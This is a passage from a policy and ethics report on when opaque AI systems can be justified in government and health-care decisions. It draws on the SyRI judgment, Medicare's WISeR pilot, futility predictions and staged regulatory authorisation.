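In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague applied this test to SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. The law behind SyRI let agencies combine many categories of personal data, including records of work, housing, debts, education and benefits. Software compared the data with a risk model and flagged people who might deserve investigation. The government did not automatically tell people they had been flagged. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers challenged the law.

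The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate and important aim. It did not decide whether the law was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis, because the scheme failed on necessity and proportionality anyway. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had not given the court the information it needed to verify the government's account of the system. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI simply compared records or was closer to a self-learning system, and the court couldn't tell who was right.

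This mattered particularly because the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. The court saw a risk that the model would link people to fraud because of low income or a migrant background, and it couldn't check whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. It held that the law didn't strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting people's private lives, and therefore breached Article 8. The government didn't appeal.

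The judgment closely fits Lazar's argument, because the court in effect asked for a justification it could verify and the government gave it only assurances. The government's worry about people gaming the system may have been a reason not to publish the model, but it was a poor reason to leave the judges unable to check it.

The court objected to SyRI's secrecy, not its complexity, so the judgment does not amount to a ban on black boxes. A government using an unexplainable neural network could show a court the network's inputs, what it predicts, and how often it wrongly flags people in different neighbourhoods. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, but it would give judges far more to examine than they had with SyRI.

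### When good reasons accompany a wrong decision

The most serious objection to relying on justification is that reasons for a policy may not justify a particular decision. For example, a health service might give livers to the patients whom a well-tested black-box model predicts will benefit most. If the model mistakenly ranks one woman last, the service can truthfully write to her that livers are scarce, that expected benefit is a fair criterion, and that the model predicts it better than doctors do. But it could send the same letter to every patient it turns down, so the letter gives her no reason to think the model is right about her.

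One reply draws on John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which Buijsman summarises. A fair trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the procedure is just if it gets the right result often enough, and individual verdicts are justified when courts apply it consistently. This reply is partly right, because no hospital can avoid every mistake, and a patient can't fairly demand a procedure that never makes one. But a fair trial also lets the defendant answer the evidence and appeal. The comparison supports the hospital only if the patient can do something similar, and a letter about the general policy doesn't enable her to.

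The comparison with appeal courts is less successful. A trial judge has to defend a conclusion she reached herself, while the hospital's staff would be writing reasons for a conclusion they received from a machine. Babic and colleagues also admit that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, however good the trial judge's written reasons were. So the actual cause of a decision matters when it suggests that the decision had nothing to do with the reasons given. With an opaque model, people often can't tell whether the decision was related to those reasons.

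Babic and colleagues accept that people can produce false justifications, but point out that a stated reason exposes the decision-maker to scrutiny. This scrutiny works when the reason is specific enough to be proved false. Suppose a hospital says it ranks kidney patients only by urgency, waiting time and expected years of life gained. If Tom does better on all three than the patient directly above him, the hospital cannot honestly defend the ranking, and he can prove this without knowing anything about the model.

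If Tom has waited longer but would gain fewer years, the order depends on how much each criterion counts. The hospital can defend the order if it has published those weights and can show that the model follows them. If the weights exist only inside the network, the hospital can still say that all three criteria matter, but that would equally justify putting Tom first. Reviewers can therefore catch glaring errors but miss errors in close cases, where the model's weighting decides the order.

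The best reply is to design the process so that the reasons given are the ones that produced the decision. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score highly enough. Every other claim goes to an employee, who assesses it without help from the AI. Any rejection is therefore made by a person who can state her reasons, and the claimant can argue with her. The software is still a black box, but the only decisions it makes alone are approvals, which nobody wants to contest.

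The arrangement depends on the employee judging the claim afresh, but she may be suspicious of it simply because the software didn't approve it. It also works only if the organisation can approve every deserving claim. A transplant service can't, because a liver given to one patient isn't available for the next. If a doctor re-examines a patient the model ranked last and moves her up, another patient moves down and may also want to know why.

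## When an unexplainable system can be justified

Rules that call for explainability often allow conditional exceptions. The Horizon Europe guidance by Dainow and Brey calls for a formal justification when people can't trace or understand a system's decisions. Applicants must search rigorously for suitable tools before concluding that they can't meet an ethical requirement. If they still think meeting it is technically impossible, approval depends partly on how important the requirement is for that system.

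A company can't qualify for the exception just by citing its intellectual property. Dainow and Brey hold that trade secrets don't excuse a lack of transparency if the company could protect them another way, such as by showing the details in confidence to a trusted third party. They also want independent auditors to be able to examine AI systems and the tools developers used to build them. An auditor can test even a neural network from the outside by running thousands of cases through it and comparing the outputs.

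The clause on human oversight is odder because applicants may do without oversight if they have compelling reasons, but their justification should still explain how people will understand and override the system's decisions. The developer of a black box can offer a way to override its decisions but not to understand them, so this exception is of little use to the developers most likely to want it.

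For medical devices, the standard BS/AAMI 34971 applies general risk management rules to machine learning. According to the MHRA, it calls for a justification and appropriate mitigations where a system is too opaque to explain fully. This is broad enough that a manufacturer might write that neural networks are complex and that a doctor will check every output, although experiments suggest that doctors miss many of a system's errors. Regulators need a way to judge whether a justification is good enough.

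### Six conditions

The exception clauses and the arguments from reliability and rights together suggest six conditions. Each has support in the literature, but the combined list and the details marked as additions below are this report's own synthesis.

1. No explainable alternative performs comparably.
2. The system improves real decisions, including for the groups it is most likely to serve badly.
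3. The deployer publishes general information about the system.
4. Someone can give reasons for the final decision.
5. The affected person can contest the decision and obtain a remedy.
6. Someone monitors the system and can stop it.

**No comparable alternative.** This condition comes from Rudin's proposals on interpretable models and from the necessity test in human rights law. It is difficult to apply because someone must decide what counts as comparable. Suppose that among 1,000 sick patients, an opaque model finds 930 and a readable one finds 920. London would say that the ten extra patients matter more than readability. Rudin would probably reply that a little more work on the readable model would close the gap. It would help to require the hospital to decide how large a gap would justify opacity before it sees the results, because afterwards it could choose a margin that suits the product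 it prefers.

**Benefit for real decisions and for subgroups.** London calls for trials that measure patient outcomes, and Buijsman adds that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. The racial gap in the hospital risk score is why groups should be evaluated separately. People disagree about how much evidence a deployer needs before deployment, and there may never be enough for small groups. The deployer could then disclose the gap in evidence publicly and supervise the system more closely for those patients (also this report's own suggestion).

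**General information.** Dainow and Brey say that developers must openly communicate a system's purpose, capabilities, limitations, benefits and risks. Lazar's argument about public power also supports this requirement. It is the least disputed of the six, since even someone who cares only about reliability needs to know which uses the developer has tested. People disagree about disclosing details that would help users game the system or competitors copy it, but a deployer can show those details to an auditor or a court.

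The most disputed condition is that a person must give reasons for the final decision. Babic and colleagues argue for it, as does Górski, but London holds that a proven improvement in results can be enough to justify the system without it. The condition is worth little unless the person who gives the reasons also has the power to decide differently. An official who has to follow the software's output can still write a letter giving reasons, but those reasons had no effect on the decision.

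**Contest and remedy.** Dainow and Brey say AI must not make decisions about fundamental personal issues, including health, without human oversight and a way to seek redress. Ploug and Holm ask for enough information to contest a diagnosis. The remedy must also be timely, because winning an appeal after six months does little for someone who spent those months in pain. Opponents of a right to an explanation could accept this condition, since a new decision by someone else may be a better remedy than an explanation of the model.

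The deployer of an unexplainable system should monitor it and be able to stop it. Dainow and Brey require developers to document how they will detect harmful effects, stop them and prevent them from happening again. Véliz and colleagues explain that testing must continue because a reliable model can become unreliable when the world changes. It would also help if, before using the system, the deployer set the level of harm at which it must be stopped. Whoever decides whether to stop it shouldn't earn more if it keeps running.

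The burden of proof falls mainly on the developer and the deployer. They chose the system, they hold most of the evidence, and under the exception clauses they are already expected to provide the justification. The SyRI judgment shows that a government can lose in court when it asks the court to take its word. But on London's argument, once a hospital has shown in a fair comparison that an opaque system would save more lives, part of the burden shifts to anyone who still wants the interpretable one. They should explain why its other benefits are worth the extra deaths.

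How strictly to apply the conditions depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The following four cases differ on both.

### A tool that flags scans for a radiologist

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to mark suspicious areas on chest scans. A radiologist reads each scan and writes a report, then looks at the marks and decides whether to change the report.

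An unexplainable system that helps a radiologist read scans is fairly easy to justify. Readable models for images are hard to build, so there may be no equally good alternative, although the hospital should ask the vendor which others it tried. The radiologist can point to a nodule in the left lung and defend her report without mentioning the software. A patient who doubts the report can ask another radiologist to read the same scan.

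The hospital still has to show that the marks help, which it can do by comparing the two versions of each report that this way of working produces. Suppose the radiologists change 200 of 10,000 reports after seeing the marks, and follow-up shows that 120 changes were right and 80 were wrong. If the two kinds of change are equally serious, the tool has helped a little. The hospital can also break the figures down by age, sex or type of scanner to see whether some patients did worse.

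The hospital's use of the network is harder to justify if the network clears normal-looking scans without a radiologist reading them. If it clears 6,000 scans and misses a disease in 1 in 1,000 of those, six patients go home undiagnosed. Radiologists might have missed more than six, so this use could be justified too. But the hospital would need strong evidence of that, and nobody could give a cleared patient any reason beyond the network's track record. The hospital should at least have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans.

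### Software that prescribes acne treatment

Suppose a state runs a pilot in which a company's software issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after the software makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

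The early stages will reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If there are none in the first 500, it could still be up to 0.6 percent. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 60 percent chance of not appearing among the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for a cream that might irritate the skin, but not for chemotherapy.

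The evidence will be more limited for some groups. Redness can be harder to see on dark skin, for example. If 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin and the software makes no serious mistakes with them, its rate of serious mistakes for that group could still be almost 6 percent.

If the software is a black box, its main weakness is that it doesn't obviously need to be one. A published flowchart might choose among a handful of creams just as well, and patients could see the reason for their prescription. The state could test this cheaply by having physicians compare the two on the same patients. But a patient who dislikes the prescription can decline it and see a doctor, which is a better remedy than most people have against an algorithm. The pilot looks justified as an experiment, as long as patients know that software is prescribing. Before the service becomes permanent, the company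 should have to show that it does better than the flowchart.

### Medicare's AI-assisted approvals

Since January 2026, Medicare, the US insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, has tested AI-assisted reviews in six states. Under the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), patients in those states need advance approval for 13 kinds of service, such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays six technology companies to review the requests, and a clinician has to review every denial.

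PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that roughly 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved on first submission, and that the share rose to 84 percent after physician review. Reviewers therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests that did not pass at first (22 of every 38).

These percentages were public before the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained records by suing CMS. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), which started the lawsuit in March, already includes them and attributes them to officials, citing the *Washington Post*. Nonalgorithmic, however, presents the percentages alongside the records and suggests that the public learned of them from the records.

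EFF's September account of the first 1,000 or so pages of records reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These findings support the worry about high denial rates, but the account doesn't repeat the Texas percentages, so it doesn't confirm them.

It is also unclear whether the 22 requests were mistakes by the AI. If the software approves clear cases and passes the rest to a clinician, it hasn't refused anyone. In KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, the head of Humata, another of the companies, describes a similar system, which he says gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data support approval. By that figure, about one deserving request in eight has to wait, and how bad that is depends on the length of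 the wait.

EFF's complaint compares the Texas rates with the 92 percent of requests approved in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. This comparison is weak because WISeR covers services that CMS chose as prone to waste or fraud, and the 92 percent includes partial approvals. An approval rate for Ohio would be even weaker evidence about AI, because the Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready.

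None of these numbers measures how many of the final denials were wrong. CMS could estimate that by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials.

Other documents are more damaging. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second release of over 800 pages in October. It includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. In Washington state, some letters were blank or incomplete, and a blank letter gives a patient little basis for contesting a decision.

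The companies also have a financial reason to deny requests. They receive a share of the savings, up to 20 percent according to EFF's complaint, and lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Poor quality scores cut their pay by only 5 to 10 percent. Suppose a company with a 20 percent share correctly denies 1,000 requests worth $1,000 each and earns $200,000. If it also wrongly denies 200 more and patients overturn 50 of those, it is paid for 1,150 denials. Even after a 10 percent penalty, it earns $207,000, which is $7,000 more than it would have earned without the wrong denials.

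Some evidence suggests that the programme does what CMS wanted. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*. Relative to other states, use of epidural steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15 percent in the first six months, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. But a fall in use can't show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it, and the data weren't limited to people on Medicare.

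The companies blamed most of the problems on a rushed start, and Hanson notes that the letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care. But he also cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where approval alone took four to eight weeks. Patients used to have the whole procedure within about two weeks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the document launching the pilot to Congress before it took effect. That is a problem for anyone who, like Lazar, thinks power needs proper authority as well as good results.

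On the public evidence, WISeR isn't justified in its current form. Software that checks requests against Medicare's written coverage rules might do the same job and give reasons, but CMS hasn't published a comparison of the two. Replacing the AI with an interpretable model would not fix the blank letters, the delays or the payment formula. Those faults would be just as serious if clerks reviewed the requests by hand. CMS should correct them before extending the programme to cancer treatment or air ambulances, which its 2025 planning document lists as possibilities.

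### Predictions used to withdraw life-sustaining treatment

Doctors in intensive care sometimes judge that further treatment is futile, meaning that it is very unlikely to work or that the likely result isn't worth pursuing. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) argue that, under certain conditions, AI could ethically help prevent or settle disputes about futility. For example, software might list where the doctors and the family agree and disagree, so that they stop arguing over a mistaken fact.

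Predicting survival is riskier, because a prediction of death can be self-fulfilling. Suppose 100 patients have the same severe brain injury, and 10 of them would survive if treatment continued (all numbers are invented). Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of them, chosen without regard to their individual chances, and all 80 die. Of the 20 who stay on treatment, 2 survive. Only 2 of the 100 patients in the records survived, so a model trained on those records predicts a 2 percent chance of survival when the real chance with treatment is 10 percent.

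If the hospital withdraws treatment from everyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 5 percent, the next 100 such patients will all die, including ten who could have lived. Their deaths will make the model look almost perfect, and more data from the same hospital would only make its predictions more confident. Researchers could learn more from places where doctors withdraw treatment less often. In Canada, for instance, doctors can't withdraw treatment unilaterally, and the final decision belongs to an independent board or to the person who decides on the patient's behalf.

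Even a correct prediction would not settle whether to treat the patient. Prince and colleagues point out that any threshold for calling treatment futile, whether 1 percent or 0.01 percent, is arbitrary, and that a patient may reasonably want a very small chance when the alternative is certain death. Doctors also sometimes call treatment futile when the real reason is its cost, and a low score from a black box would make that easier to hide.

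Families aren't a perfect safeguard either. In research that Prince and colleagues cite, people deciding for a patient misjudge her wishes in a third to a half of cases. Earp and colleagues have proposed a model trained on a patient's own writing and records to predict what she would want. Nobody has built it yet, and it would apply only to patients who can no longer decide. If it worked, a family could treat its prediction as evidence and respond with information that wasn't in the model's data.

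An opaque prediction could be one piece of evidence in a discussion of this kind while treatment continues, but it can't justify withdrawing treatment over the family's objection. The hospital can't show that the model is accurate for patients who would have gone on being treated, and no remedy is possible once the patient has died.

### Authorising a system in stages

If a system would have helped patients, a regulator that waits for complete evidence also lets them come to harm. The UK MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (September 2026) proposes a compromise of staged authorisation and continuous monitoring, so that a system can reach some patients while the evidence is still coming in. The Commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a GP, write that the people they heard from were debating how to use AI in health care, not whether to use it. The chairs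 want regulation to keep out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready".

A staged rollout works best when everyone knows in advance what would stop it. Suppose a regulator expects a tool to cause 2 serious errors per 1,000 patients and plans to halt it if there are 6 or more among the first 1,000. If the tool is as safe as expected, the chance of halting it by bad luck is less than 2 percent. If its true rate is 8 per 1,000, there is about an 81 percent chance that the rule will stop it and a 19 percent chance that the tool will go on to the next stage. On average, eight patients will suffer a serious error before the regulator makes that decision.

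Learning this way exposes the first patients to more of the risk, so they should know that they are taking part in an early stage and be able to refuse. The chairs also insist on considering what a change means for everyone, not only the majority. In a staged scheme, this means checking who the early patients were, because a tool's success in two city hospitals is weak evidence that it will work for elderly patients in the countryside.

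The hypothetical acne pilot roughly fits this pattern, but WISeR doesn't, because it started in six states at once with software that one of the participating companies had told CMS was unfinished.

### What monitoring can replace

Monitoring can serve some of the purposes people expect explanations to serve. A hospital can notice that a tool has begun to miss more cases, and turn it off, without knowing the cause. Monitoring may be all the hospital needs if the tool is reliable and its mistakes soon become visible and are easy to correct.

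How quickly people find a fault depends on how many decisions they check. Suppose an AI prescriber writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 50 of them, and after an update 1 percent are wrong. The physician has about a 40 percent chance of seeing an error in the first week and an 87 percent chance within four weeks. By then, about 40 patients have received a wrong prescription. These figures assume she recognises every error she sees. An explanation might have exposed the fault before the update reached anyone, but only if it was faithful and someone read it.

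Some delegates at the MHRA workshop warned that having a second AI do the checking could itself create safety risks. One participant asked how anyone would know which model was right if the two disagreed, and what would happen if both were wrong.

Monitoring fails when nobody sees what would have happened under a different decision. A hospital that withdraws treatment never learns which patients would have survived, and Medicare doesn't automatically learn which of the patients it turned down needed the injection. CMS quickly noticed late letters and a broken website because those are easy to count, but finding wrong denials requires doctors to review the cases.

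It also fails if people monitor the wrong thing, such as how well the hospital risk score predicts costs.

Monitoring measures how often a system is wrong. Even if it accurately shows that a benefits agency's system is right 99 percent of the time, one applicant in every hundred still gets the wrong decision. Those applicants need someone who will review their cases and has the authority to change the result.
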